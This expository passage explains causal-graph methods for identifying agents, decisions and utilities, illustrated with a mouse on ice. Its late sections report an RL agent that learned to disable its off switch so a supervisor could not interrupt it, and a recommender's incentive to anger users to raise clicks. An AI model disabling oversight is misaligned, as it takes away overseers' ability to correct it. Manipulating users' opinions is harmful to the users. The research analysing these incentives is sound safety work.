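The same method reveals which way causation runs. Suppose two keepers, Ann and Bob, take turns on duty, and the cheese is on the right in 90% of Ann's rounds and 20% of Bob's. The mouse might have noticed this pattern without knowing whether the keepers decide where the cheese goes or the cheese's position decides who works. The tester now announces that Bob will cover every round. If the keepers place the cheese, the mouse should go left. If the cheese's position decides who works, the announcement doesn't affect where the cheese is, and the mouse should do what it did before. The mouse has to know which is true to respond correctly to every announcement of this kind.

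Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents with limited regret, whose expected utility falls short of the maximum by at most a set amount. The errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may be missing. If the mouse on the dry floor has a regret of up to 0.1, it may switch slightly too early or too late, and the tester's estimate of q could be anywhere from about 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 randomly generated environments, recovered causal models from the choices of such agents, and measured how the errors varied with the regret. They prove the converse as well, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

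Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model, so someone who knew what the agent would do under every shift could reconstruct the model. Under the theorem, the agent can store this information in any form, including a huge table that lists the best choice for each shift.

The theorem is also relevant to the frozen language model. Richens and Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, let the policy take a description of the shift as an input. The policy can therefore be a fixed function, like a language model that reads about the new gravity in its prompt. They still call this adaptation, citing the earlier paper's definition of agents. In this sense, a system can adapt with its parameters frozen, as long as it can receive information about the change.

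An agent can pass the test for agency without meeting the theorem's conditions. The test requires only that the agent's rule change in some way when the world changes, whereas the theorem requires the agent to respond well to every mixture of changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove this. The theorem also doesn't apply to a thermostat taken together with its designers, or to a policy taken together with its training process, if the system adapts by being rebuilt or retrained.

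### Decisions that act through other variables

The original mouse doesn't meet the requirement of an unmediated task, because its choice affects its chance of getting cheese only through its position on the ice. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says this restricts the theorem to a very limited set of tasks. The theorem doesn't cover even a smart sprinkler controller, because watering works by making the lawn humid. Richens and Everitt had expected the result to extend to such cases, since they used the requirement mainly to simplify their proofs.

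*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension to mediated tasks. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), gives an algorithm that starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards. For each variable, it finds the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches, uses them to calculate the variable's probabilities, and infers which other variables affect it directly. If there are several agents, only one has to adapt perfectly. The algorithm treats the other agents' decisions as ordinary chance variables with fixed policies, and the model it recovers can then be used to find the best policy for each of those agents.

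The workshop algorithm also assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, and that the person running the algorithm already knows the utility function and the variables immediately surrounding the decision in the graph. The decision must affect the utility directly, not only through other variables. Even then, the algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities for variables that the decision directly affects.

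The mouse on ice has no direct arrow from D to U, and the algorithm leaves out variables like its position X. The mouse's choices couldn't reveal how slippery the ice is anyway. The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and an optimal mouse responds only to the sign of this difference. If the tester moves the cheese in some rounds, the mouse switches direction when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If she instead swaps the mouse's final position in some rounds, it switches when she does so half the time. Neither switching point depends on whether p is 0.75 or 0.95. To respond perfectly to all these changes, the mouse needs to know only that it usually ends up where it was heading.

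## Intervening on mechanisms and finding the terminal edges

Once the tester has chosen the variables and decided which process gets the chance to adapt, she can follow Algorithm 1, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for the experiments. It takes a record of how the system behaves under every possible intervention on its object-level variables and mechanisms, and returns the mechanised causal graph with some of the mechanism edges labelled "terminal". In the mouse's graph, the terminal edge should start at the cheese, which the mouse wants for its own sake, and not at the ice, which matters only because it affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

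### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 starts with leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether there is an arrow from W to V, the tester fixes every other variable, sets W to one value and then another, and watches V, the only variable she doesn't set. If the distribution of V differs between the two settings, she draws the arrow. If it doesn't, she fixes the other variables at different values and tries again. She leaves the arrow out only if the distribution of V doesn't change under any combination of values.

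The mouse example has six variables (D, X, U and their mechanisms), so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. On the original ice, the mouse ends up in the right-hand square in 75% of rounds when D is set to 1 and 25% when D is set to 0, so there is an arrow from D to X. There is no arrow from D to U, because once the tester fixes the mouse's position, its choice doesn't affect whether it eats.

The tester checks for arrows between mechanisms in the same way. With the cheese fixed at q = 0.9, changing the ice from p = 0.75 to p = 0.25 makes the live mouse go left instead of right, so there is an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. She would have missed this arrow if she had changed the ice too little. She would also have missed it with the cheese fixed at q = 0.5, because both directions are then equally good on any ice. So she can't rule out an arrow after a single test with no response,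 though a single response is enough to establish one.

With the ice fixed at p = 0.75, moving the cheese from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 gives an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. The live mouse's graph has seven arrows: D → X, X → U, one from each mechanism to its own variable, and the two mechanism edges. The clockwork mouse's graph has only the first five, so Algorithm 1 has no mechanism edges to label.

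Leave-one-out discovery also works when mechanisms affect each other in a loop, because the tester sets every variable except one by hand. In the job market, for example, the tester can break the loop by setting the worker's rule. If only hard workers go to university, the firm does best to hire graduates and reject everyone else. If only lazy workers go, it does best to reject graduates and hire everyone else. The firm's rule changes with the worker's, so there is an arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's. The tester can then set the firm's rule to test for an arrow the other way.

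Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns the correct graph. The proof takes one line, since an arrow from W to V means that V's equation depends on W, and the procedure checks for that dependence.

### Cutting a variable off from its effects

The arrows alone don't show what the mouse wants. Its rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so the graph is consistent with the mouse trying to reach the right-hand square for its own sake.

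We face the same problem with a person who takes the better-paid of two jobs. They might want the money for what it buys, or they might be a miser who enjoys having it. If money stopped buying anything, most people would no longer care which job paid more, but the miser still would. Algorithm 1 similarly cuts a variable off from everything it affects and checks whether the decision rule still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism.

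The tester makes the cut with what Kenton and colleagues call a structural mechanism intervention. This is an intervention on a variable's mechanism that makes the variable ignore its object-level parents:

$$P(V \mid \text{parents of } V, \text{do}(\tilde{V} = \tilde{v})) = P(V \mid \text{do}(\tilde{V} = \tilde{v}))$$

The intervention therefore applies to the variable the arrow points to. To stop X from affecting U, the tester changes how U works. This is fairly imprecise, because it also stops any other parents of U from affecting it.

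Let a be the chance that the mouse ends up on the right after choosing right, and b the chance that it ends up there after choosing left. These two numbers make up $\tilde{X}$. An intervention on $\tilde{X}$ is structural if a = b. The tester could put the mouse in the right-hand square in every round (a = b = 1) or toss a coin to decide where to put it (a = b = 0.5). Ice with p = 0.5 is also structural, since the mouse's choice then has no effect on where it ends up.

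Similarly, let c be the chance of cheese for a mouse in the right-hand square and d the chance for a mouse in the left-hand square. An intervention on $\tilde{U}$ is structural if c = d. For instance, the tester could give the mouse cheese in 60% of rounds, whichever square it is in.

The cut has to apply in every round so that the mouse can learn about it. If the tester handed the mouse its cheese in only one round, the mouse's rule would still depend on the ice, and she would wrongly conclude that the mouse cares about the right-hand square for its own sake.

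### The two conditions for a terminal edge

A mechanism edge from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal if it meets two conditions. The conditions differ in which variable the tester cuts off, whether the response should persist, and how many ways of cutting she has to consider.

1. There is at least one way of cutting W off from all its children, with the other mechanisms held at some setting, under which $\tilde{V}$ still responds to a change in $\tilde{W}$.
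2. Under every way of cutting V off from all its children, and every setting of the other mechanisms, $\tilde{V}$ does not respond to any change in $\tilde{W}$.

The first condition tests whether W matters for its own sake, and the second tests whether V responds because of the effects V can have. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the mouse has no reason to change it when the cheese moves.

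Kenton and colleagues word the first condition less clearly. They require a response after removing W's effects "by means of any structural mechanism interventions", where "any" could mean "some" or "every". Their pseudocode shows that it means "some", because it marks the edge as soon as it finds one response. "Every" would also be too strict. If the tester held the ice at "always ends up on the right", even a mouse that valued cheese for its own sake would have no reason to respond when the cheese moved.

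The text just before the definition is more misleading. To find out whether V adapts for a downstream reason, it suggests testing whether V's mechanism still responds when V's children stop responding to V. A continued response counts against this, but a reader could easily assume that it counts in favour, as it does in the similarly worded test for W in the previous sentence. Leventov noticed this and proposed changing the wording to whether V's mechanism stops responding, which matches the formal definition. The misleading wording appears in Kenton and colleagues' revision of 24 August 2022.

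The definition also needs care when W is a child of V, as X is of D. Cutting V off from W then means changing W's mechanism, which the tester is supposed to vary. The sensible reading is that she varies it only among settings in which W does not depend on V.

In full, Algorithm 1 has four steps:

1. Use leave-one-out discovery to find all the arrows among the object-level variables and mechanisms.
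2. Check that the arrows fit the definition of a mechanised model. If they don't, stop with an error.
3. For each mechanism edge from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$, cut W off from its children and vary $\tilde{W}$. If $\tilde{V}$ responds under any such cut, mark the edge as terminal.
4. For the same edge, cut V off from its children and vary $\tilde{W}$ again. If $\tilde{V}$ responds under any such cut, remove the mark.

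If W has no children in the graph, there is nothing to cut in step 3, so every mechanism edge from $\tilde{W}$ gets a mark. If V has no children, there is nothing to cut in step 4, so every mechanism edge into $\tilde{V}$ loses its mark, and V can therefore never be a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 labels every edge correctly if the tester can make structural mechanism interventions on every variable. The proof is again a single line. The algorithm checks the conditions in the definitions, so the procedure matches the definition of a terminal edge. Whether terminal edges correspond to what agents want needs a separate argument, with further assumptions about how agents behave.

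### Applying the conditions to the mouse

The chance that a mouse finds cheese is ac + (1 − a)d if it goes right and bc + (1 − b)d if it goes left. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$P(U=1 \mid \text{right}) - P(U=1 \mid \text{left}) = (a-b)(c-d)$$

The first factor measures how much the mouse's choice affects its position, and the second measures how much its position affects its chance of cheese. In the original set-up they are 0.5 and 0.8, so going right is better by 0.4. Cutting D off from X makes the first factor zero, and cutting X off from U makes the second factor zero. In either case, the mouse gains nothing by choosing one direction over the other.

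| What the tester does | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Moves the cheese (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Reverses the ice (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Feeds the mouse in 60% of rounds, wherever it is | 0.60 | 0.60 | either |
| Feeds it the same way and reverses the ice | 0.60 | 0.60 | either |
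| Always puts the mouse in the right-hand square | 0.90 | 0.90 | either |
| Always puts it there and moves the cheese | 0.10 | 0.10 | either |

The fourth and fifth rows test the edge from the ice. When the tester feeds the mouse wherever it is, reversing the ice gives the mouse no reason to change direction. So the edge from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ fails the first condition, at least for this way of feeding the mouse.

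The last two rows test the edge from the cheese. U has no children, so this edge passes the first condition automatically. For the second condition, the tester cuts D off from X by always putting the mouse in the right-hand square. Moving the cheese then reduces how often the mouse eats from 90% of rounds to 10%. But choosing left wouldn't help, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule. A mouse with no preference might still switch, so the tester has to assume that it breaks ties the same way each time.

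These are only a few of the possible interventions, and the conditions cover all of them. We can check the rest, starting with the deterministic rules. X can copy D, invert it, always be 0 or always be 1. U can respond to X in the same four ways, which makes 16 pairs of rules.

| | U copies X | U inverts X | U is always 0 | U is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X copies D** | right | left | either | either |
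| **X inverts D** | left | right | either | either |
| **X is always 0** | either | either | either | either |
| **X is always 1** | either | either | either | either |

The mouse has a strict preference in only four of the 16 cases. Rules that involve chance add no new kinds of case, because the better choice depends only on the signs of a − b and c − d. X affects the mouse's preference as if it copied D when a is greater than b, inverted D when a is less than b, and were constant when a equals b. The same goes for c, d and U.

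In the table, changing the ice moves us up or down a column, and changing the cheese moves us along a row. Either change can turn "right" into "left", so both mechanism edges exist. Cutting X off from U leaves only the two right-hand columns, where changing the ice never affects the preference, so the edge from the ice isn't terminal. The edge from the cheese is terminal, but cutting D off from X leaves only the two bottom rows, where changing the cheese never affects the preference.

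A tester could easily miss the difference between the two mice. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does as well as possible in 14 of the 16 cases in the table. It does worse than the live mouse only when one of X and U copies its parent and the other inverts its parent.

Kenton and colleagues use the first two cells of the top row to prove that their method identifies decisions. When a longer chain of variables connects a decision to a utility variable, the tester makes each variable in the chain copy the one before it and removes the decision's effect on all other variables. The agent then chooses whatever makes the utility variable 1. If the tester inverts the last step, the agent has to make the opposite choice.

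### Ends and means

The test can be shortened to "a decision responds to its utility" only if someone has already labelled the utility. Carey gives a similar summary in his comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, where he describes the test as checking for a path from a utility function to a policy. Algorithm 1 starts without labels, and it can't identify the utility from a response alone, because the mouse's rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese.

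An agent's decision rule has to respond to the mechanisms of variables that are only means to its ends, because an agent that ignored its means would be bad at achieving its ends. A decision rule's response to a variable's mechanism therefore doesn't show that the agent values the variable itself. To test that, the tester has to cut the variable off from its effects and check whether the decision rule still responds.

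Suppose a second mouse also likes the right-hand square because it is warm, and values being there 0.3 times as much as a piece of cheese. For this mouse, the advantage of going right is

$$(a-b)(c-d+0.3)$$

On the original ice this is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and on the reversed ice it is −0.55. Moving the cheese to the left on the original ice makes it 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.3) = −0.25. The second mouse therefore changes direction in response to both interventions, like the first, and has the same mechanism edges.

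The tester now feeds both mice in 60% of rounds, wherever they are. The first mouse stops responding to the ice. The second still wants to be warm, so going right is still better for it by 0.15 on the original ice and worse by 0.15 on the reversed ice. Its edge from the ice, $\tilde{X}$, to $\tilde{D}$ remains, and is terminal. If the tester then also puts the second mouse in a square regardless of its choice, the choice no longer affects its warmth, and it too stops responding to the ice.

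Edges that aren't terminal are also informative. Kenton and colleagues use adaptation to distinguish influence that a system exerts in a goal-directed way from influence that its decision happens to have. Suppose the mouse leaves footprints in the frost. Its choice affects where the footprints are, but it would go the same way if the frost were too hard to take footprints. There is no mechanism edge from the footprints to the mouse's decision rule, so they are a side effect. There is a mechanism edge from the mouse's position to its rule, because the mouse is trying to control where it ends up, though only as a way of getting cheese.

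A decision rule can even respond to the mechanism of something the decision doesn't affect. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and before the mouse chooses, a light comes on at one end. The light is on the same side as the cheese in 80% of rounds. A mouse that heads for the light on the original ice finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

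If the tester rewires the light so that it is on the wrong side in 80% of rounds, heading for it succeeds only 35% of the time, and the mouse does better by heading away from it. The mouse's rule changes, so there is a mechanism edge from the light to the rule, although the mouse has no influence over the light. The edge isn't terminal, because the light affects only the mouse's choice. Cutting off the light's effects therefore means making that choice ignore the light, and then the light's reliability no longer matters.

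### What the second condition excludes

In their announcement, Kenton and colleagues describe terminal edges roughly, using only the first condition. They say the edge from the cheese must be terminal because U has no children. This gives the right answer for the mouse, but by the same argument some very simple objects would also count as agents.

In a small closed room, a lever connects two metal springs, A and B, so that A's length affects B's. A spring's temperature is part of its mechanism, because metal springs soften slightly as they warm and so give more under a load. When the tester attaches a heater to B, B warms the room, which warms A and softens it. There is therefore a mechanism edge from $\tilde{B}$ to $\tilde{A}$, opposite to the object-level arrow A → B, just as the mouse's edge from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ runs against the chain from D to U.

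She has to heat only B. Turning up the heating in the room would soften both springs, changing two mechanisms at once, so she couldn't tell whether one affects the other.

B has no children, so the edge meets the first condition. By itself, that condition would imply that spring A chooses its length to control the length of spring B. The second condition rules this out, because A's softening does not depend on its effect on B. When the tester removes the lever, A no longer affects B, but it still softens when she heats B, because the heat travels through the room.

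The tester also has to try every cut, because a single cut can mislead her. Suppose she insulates A from the room, so that heat can reach it only through the metal lever. If she removes the lever, A stops affecting B and also stops responding to B's temperature. She would see the same thing with a mouse. But she could also clamp B at a fixed length and leave the lever in place. A then has no effect on B's length, but it still softens because the lever carries heat, and one such response is enough to remove the mark from the edge.

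The same strictness can exclude something that does learn from its results. The simple-minded mouse repeats its direction after finding cheese and switches after finding none. If it goes right in the first round with probability 0.8, moving the cheese from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 on the original ice still reduces its chance of going right in the second round from 0.70 to 0.30, as it did when the mouse tossed a fair coin.

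Now the tester cuts D off from X, so that the mouse finds cheese with some probability s whichever way it chooses. Its chance of going right in the second round is

$$0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s$$

If she decides by coin toss where to put the mouse, s is 0.5 wherever the cheese is, and the mouse doesn't respond when the cheese moves. If she always puts the mouse in the right-hand square, s equals q, and moving the cheese reduces the mouse's chance of going right from 0.74 to 0.26. This mouse is superstitious, because it treats the cheese as a reward for its choice even when the choice made no difference.

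Because this mouse responds under one of the cuts, its edge from the cheese isn't terminal, and the formal test doesn't count its choice as a decision. If it had started with a fair coin, the chance would have been 0.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 under every cut, and it would have passed. Both mice learn in the same way and differ only in whether they initially prefer one side. The exact definition suits an ideal agent that never changes its rule without a reason, which Kenton and colleagues assume in their proofs. A tester using real animals would need to allow for some superstition, for example by comparing how strongly the mouse responds before and after the cut.

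## Reading decisions, goals and agents from the labelled graph

Algorithm 1 gives the tester a graph with marks on its terminal edges, but it doesn't name any decisions, utilities or agents. Kenton and colleagues add these labels with Algorithm 2, which needs no further experiments. It has three rules:

1. If a terminal edge points into a variable's mechanism, the variable is a decision.
2. If a terminal edge leaves a variable's mechanism, the variable is a utility.
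3. If terminal edges connect the mechanisms of two variables, directly or through other mechanisms, the variables belong to the same agent. The direction of the edges doesn't matter.

All other variables are chance variables. Algorithm 2 then drops the mechanisms and keeps the object-level arrows, which leaves a game graph. Theorem 1 guarantees that the labels are correct under five assumptions about the agents and the interventions.

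The live mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. So D is a decision, U is a utility, and both belong to the same agent. The edge from $\tilde{X}$ isn't terminal, so X is a chance variable.

Kenton and colleagues also try the algorithm on a system with no agents, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. Changing how one of these variables works doesn't change how the others work, so there are no mechanism edges. Algorithm 2 therefore labels nothing and returns the chain X → Y → Z as an ordinary causal Bayesian network. The clockwork mouse is a chain of this kind, so it isn't an agent, even though its variables are called D, X and U. The two springs do have a mechanism edge, but it isn't terminal, so they aren't agents either.

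In the job market, one terminal edge connects the worker's payoff to the worker's decision, and another connects the firm's payoff to the firm's decision. The worker's and the firm's decision rules also respond to each other, but only because of the payoffs, so the edges between them aren't terminal. Algorithm 2 groups variables only by terminal edges, so it finds two agents. If it used all the mechanism edges, it would merge the worker and the firm into one agent.

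### From a game graph back to the mechanisms

Often a modeller already has a game graph and wants to know what it predicts. Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction from Algorithm 2 and draws the mechanised graph that should go with the game graph:

1. Give every variable a mechanism, with an arrow from the mechanism to the variable.
2. For each decision D and every other variable V, draw an edge from $\tilde{V}$ to $\tilde{D}$ if V is "s-reachable" from D.
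3. Mark the edge as terminal if V is a utility of the same agent and a path of arrows leads from D to V without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

The term "s-reachable" comes from Koller and Milch's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001). They wanted to solve large games by splitting them into smaller ones, so they had to work out which decision rules a player needs to know before choosing their own. In their definition, a decision D relies on a decision D′ if changing only the rule for D′ can make an optimal rule for D suboptimal.

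In their example, Alice wants to poison her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks her view of the sea. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can call a tree doctor. A simplified version has four variables: whether Alice poisons the tree (P), whether it gets sick (S), whether Bob calls the doctor (B) and whether the tree dies (T). The arrows are P → S, S → B, S → T and B → T. Alice and Bob each have a utility that depends on T.

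Suppose the tree gets sick only if Alice poisons it, and that a sick tree dies with probability 0.8 without a doctor and 0.2 with one. A dead tree adds 10 to Alice's utility, and poisoning it subtracts 4. If Bob never calls the doctor, poisoning gives her an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4. If he always calls when the tree is sick, it gives her 2 − 4 = −2. Alice therefore needs to know Bob's rule, but Bob doesn't need to know hers, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chance of survival depends only on whether he calls.

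The test for s-reachability gives the same answer from the arrows alone. We add a parent variable to V that controls V's mechanism. V is s-reachable from D if, when we already know D and everything the agent sees when choosing it, changing this new variable could still change the probabilities of the agent's utilities downstream of D.

Koller and Milch answer this by looking for an open path from the dial to those utilities. A path may run along arrows in either direction. Knowing a variable's value blocks any path through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case, the variable blocks the path unless we know its value or that of one of its descendants.

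For Alice's decision, a dial on B can affect her utility through B and T. She doesn't know B or T when she chooses, so the path is open and B is s-reachable. For Bob's decision, a dial on P can affect the tree only through S, which he has seen, so both paths from S to T are closed. Algorithm 3 therefore draws an edge from $\tilde{B}$ to $\tilde{P}$ but none from $\tilde{P}$ to $\tilde{B}$.

Because of the exception for two arrows that meet, someone who sees another person's decision may still need to know the rule behind it. In the job market, a worker's temperament and decision rule both affect whether they get a degree. Once the firm sees the degree, what it can infer about temperament depends on the worker's rule, so the rule affects whom the firm should hire. Koller and Milch give a similar example of a card player who sees an opponent's bet but not their card.

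Koller and Milch defined s-reachability only between decisions. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extended it to chance and utility variables, and Algorithm 3 uses the extended version. In the mouse's game graph, X and U are both s-reachable from D, because nothing the mouse knows blocks the path from either to the mouse's utility. Algorithm 3 therefore draws both mechanism edges and marks only the one from $\tilde{U}$ as terminal, which matches the experimental results.

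A decision never relies on a variable that isn't s-reachable from it, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If a variable is s-reachable, the decision relies on it in at least one game with the same graph, but perhaps not in the one being studied. For example, if tree doctors were useless, Alice wouldn't care whether Bob called one.

This is a limitation for someone solving a single game, but it suits the agency test, since Algorithm 1 would also try settings where the doctor does help. Kenton and colleagues use this to prove that, under the assumptions of Theorem 1, s-reachability predicts exactly which edges into decision rules the experiments will find. For each decision, Koller and Milch's method finds all the s-reachable decisions in time proportional to the number of variables in the graph.

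### What a game graph leaves out

Theorems 2 and 3 give the conditions under which a modeller can convert one kind of graph into the other and back without losing anything. By Theorem 2, if a game graph meets the assumptions of Theorem 1, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original graph, with the same decisions, utilities and agents.

Theorem 3 starts from a mechanised graph and applies the algorithms in the opposite order. This again recovers the original graph, but only under two conditions. The graph must be one that Algorithm 1 would produce from a game meeting the same assumptions, and every mechanism with an incoming mechanism edge must also have an incoming terminal edge. The second condition means that only decision rules may respond to other mechanisms.

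The springs, with their mechanism edge from $\tilde{B}$ to $\tilde{A}$, show why this condition is necessary. Algorithm 2 correctly turns their graph into the game graph A → B, with no agents, but the new graph no longer shows that heating B softens A. Algorithm 3 can't restore the mechanism edge, because it only draws such edges into decision rules and A isn't a decision. Two springs that never warm each other would give the same game graph.

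Theorem 2's conclusion can also fail when its assumptions don't hold, as with the mouse that likes the right-hand square for its warmth as well as for the cheese. Terminal edges run from both $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to the mouse's decision rule, so Algorithm 2 labels X and U as utilities. But the only path from D to U passes through X, so Algorithm 3 leaves the edge from $\tilde{U}$ unmarked. If we then apply Algorithm 2 again, it labels U, the cheese, as a chance variable.

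A modeller can avoid this by adding a separate variable for warmth, with an arrow from X. Warmth and cheese are then the two utilities, and position is only a means to both. This also fits the usual rule, which Everitt and colleagues follow, that a utility in an influence diagram has no children.

### A policy that a human can override

The mouse's ice sometimes changes the direction it chose, and a human supervisor can do the same to a machine. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with an extended Markov decision process. The ordinary version specifies the possible states and actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and the rewards. Langlois and Everitt add a function

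$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the system actually carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The function takes the whole policy as an input, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to step in, as well as one who reacts to single actions.

Kenton and colleagues' redrawn version has two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and one utility, U. Each decision affects the next state only through the action taken after any override, X₁ or X₂. A mechanism edge runs from $\tilde{X}_1$ to $\tilde{D}_1$ because the best rule for choosing D₁ depends on how the human tends to override it. Terminal edges run from $\tilde{U}$ to both decision rules, so Algorithm 2 assigns the two decisions to one agent.

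The edge from $\tilde{X}_1$ shows that the policy takes overriding into account, but not whether the agent cooperates with the human. The agent might avoid actions that the human would have to correct, or it might try to stop the human from correcting it. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor could interrupt an agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. One agent trained with evolution strategies, which search for the policy that earns the most reward, learned to disable the switch.

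An agent trained with Q-learning left the switch alone. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings, and here it credits the reward to the action carried out, even if the policy chose a different one. Langlois and Everitt prove that an agent that keeps trying every action in every state learns the policy that would be best if nobody overrode its actions. This isn't always an advantage. In another experiment, the Q-learning agent drank whisky that made many of its later actions random, while the evolved agent avoided the whisky.

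The edge from $\tilde{X}_1$ to $\tilde{D}_1$ therefore depends on the learning method. Kenton and colleagues derive the edge by assuming that the agent finds the best policy for the situation it is actually in, but Q-learning doesn't do that when a human overrides its actions.

This also affects whether the test finds an agent. A mouse might learn in the same way, crediting the result to "going right" whenever it ends up on the right. With the original cheese placement, it learns that going right gets the cheese 90% of the time and going left 10%, so it chooses right however slippery the ice is. If the tester moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the mouse switches to left.

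Now the tester cuts D off from X by tossing a coin to decide where the mouse ends up. The mouse visits both squares equally often, still learns which has more cheese, and still changes its choice when the cheese moves, although its choice no longer has an effect. So the edge from the cheese isn't terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels D as a chance variable. By the exact definition, this mouse isn't an agent, even though it learns to choose the square where the cheese usually is.

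### What a recommender is trying to control

A company that recommends content wants its system to show people posts they like, without changing their opinions to make them easier to please. Everitt and colleagues capture this kind of worry with the instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X if it can raise its utility by influencing X.

Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d instead. X's effects follow from this value, and everything else stays as the agent's real choice made it. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this can change the expected utility:

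$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \text{what the agent sees}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \text{what the agent sees}\,]$$

On the original ice, the mouse's best choice is right, which gives it a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. If its position were what it would have been after choosing left, the chance would be 0.30. The mouse therefore has an instrumental control incentive on its position.

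Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the graph has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. If it does, some set of probabilities and payoffs produces the incentive. The mouse's footprints don't affect whether it eats, so they aren't on such a path. The light that comes on near the cheese isn't either. The mouse's decision rule responds to how reliable the light is, but the mouse can't affect the light.

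A recommender that maximises clicks chooses which posts to show (D). These posts can change a user's opinions (H₂), which affect how much the user clicks (U). Because of the path D → H₂ → U, the system may have an incentive to change opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could gain by provoking strong emotions.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead. A separately trained model, M, describes the user's original opinions, H₁, and the system sees M before it chooses the posts, D. The reward, U, depends only on M and the posts. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, H₂, but H₂ no longer affects U, so no path runs from D through H₂ to U. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that the system has no instrumental control incentive over H₂.

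Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on how the company built the click predictor. Companies commonly fit such predictors to past users' behaviour, and earlier recommendations may already have changed those users' opinions.

An invented example shows the problem. The system chooses between a calm feed and an outrage feed. Users click on 40% of posts in the calm feed. In the outrage feed, they click on 30% if their opinions stay the same and on 70% if the feed makes them angry. If a share h of users become angry, past data will show a click rate of

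$$0.30(1-h) + 0.70h = 0.30 + 0.40h$$

| Share made angry by the outrage feed | Prediction for calm feed | Prediction for outrage feed, from past users | Prediction for outrage feed, if opinions stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

When its predictor is fitted to past users, the system chooses the outrage feed if that feed makes half of users angry, and the calm feed if the outrage feed makes only a tenth angry. Its policy therefore responds to how easily the feed changes people's opinions. In the mechanised graph, a change in $\tilde{H}_2$ changes the click predictor $\tilde{U}$, which changes the policy $\tilde{D}$. When the predictor instead estimates what users would click if their opinions stayed the same, the system always chooses the calm feed.

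The game graph is identical in both cases. The edge from $\tilde{H}_2$ to $\tilde{U}$ points into a utility's mechanism, so Algorithm 2 discards it, just as it discards the edge between the springs.

Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warned that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. With such a predictor, their conclusion holds. But the warning is in their text and not in the graph, so someone with only the graph couldn't tell whether the system was safe.

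Kenton and colleagues say that the path from $\tilde{H}_2$ to $\tilde{D}$ can be interpreted as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way. This is more convincing if the company keeps refitting the predictor, because angering today's users then raises the clicks that the system will predict for outrage tomorrow. If the company fits the predictor only once, the system gets the same predicted score whether a current user becomes angry or stays calm. It still chooses the outrage feed because past users became angry, so current users may be harmed either way.

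In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe another way to remove the incentive. The designer chooses a default action and scores every other action as if the user's opinions had developed as they would have under the default. If the calm feed is the default and doesn't change opinions, the outrage feed scores 0.30, because its effect on opinions no longer counts. But the designer needs to know how opinions would have developed under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't reveal this when effects build up over several steps. The system may still change opinions by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm.

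Leventov would draw the recommender differently. He thinks the user model M is already a mechanism, because it is what the system has learned about the user's preferences. In his version, arrows run from users' opinions into the learned models, and the user model and the click predictor affect each other because the system learns them together. If the click predictor were instead a fixed formula applied to the user's preferences, he would remove all the arrows into it. A change in how people react to posts then wouldn't have to change the predictor.

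His drawing shows the learning more directly, but Algorithm 1 would reject it because it has arrows from opinions into mechanisms. He still agrees with Kenton and colleagues that the result depends on how the company obtains the predictor. But a fixed formula might not be enough, because if the company fits the user model to people whose opinions the system has already changed, the formula will receive preferences that include the change.

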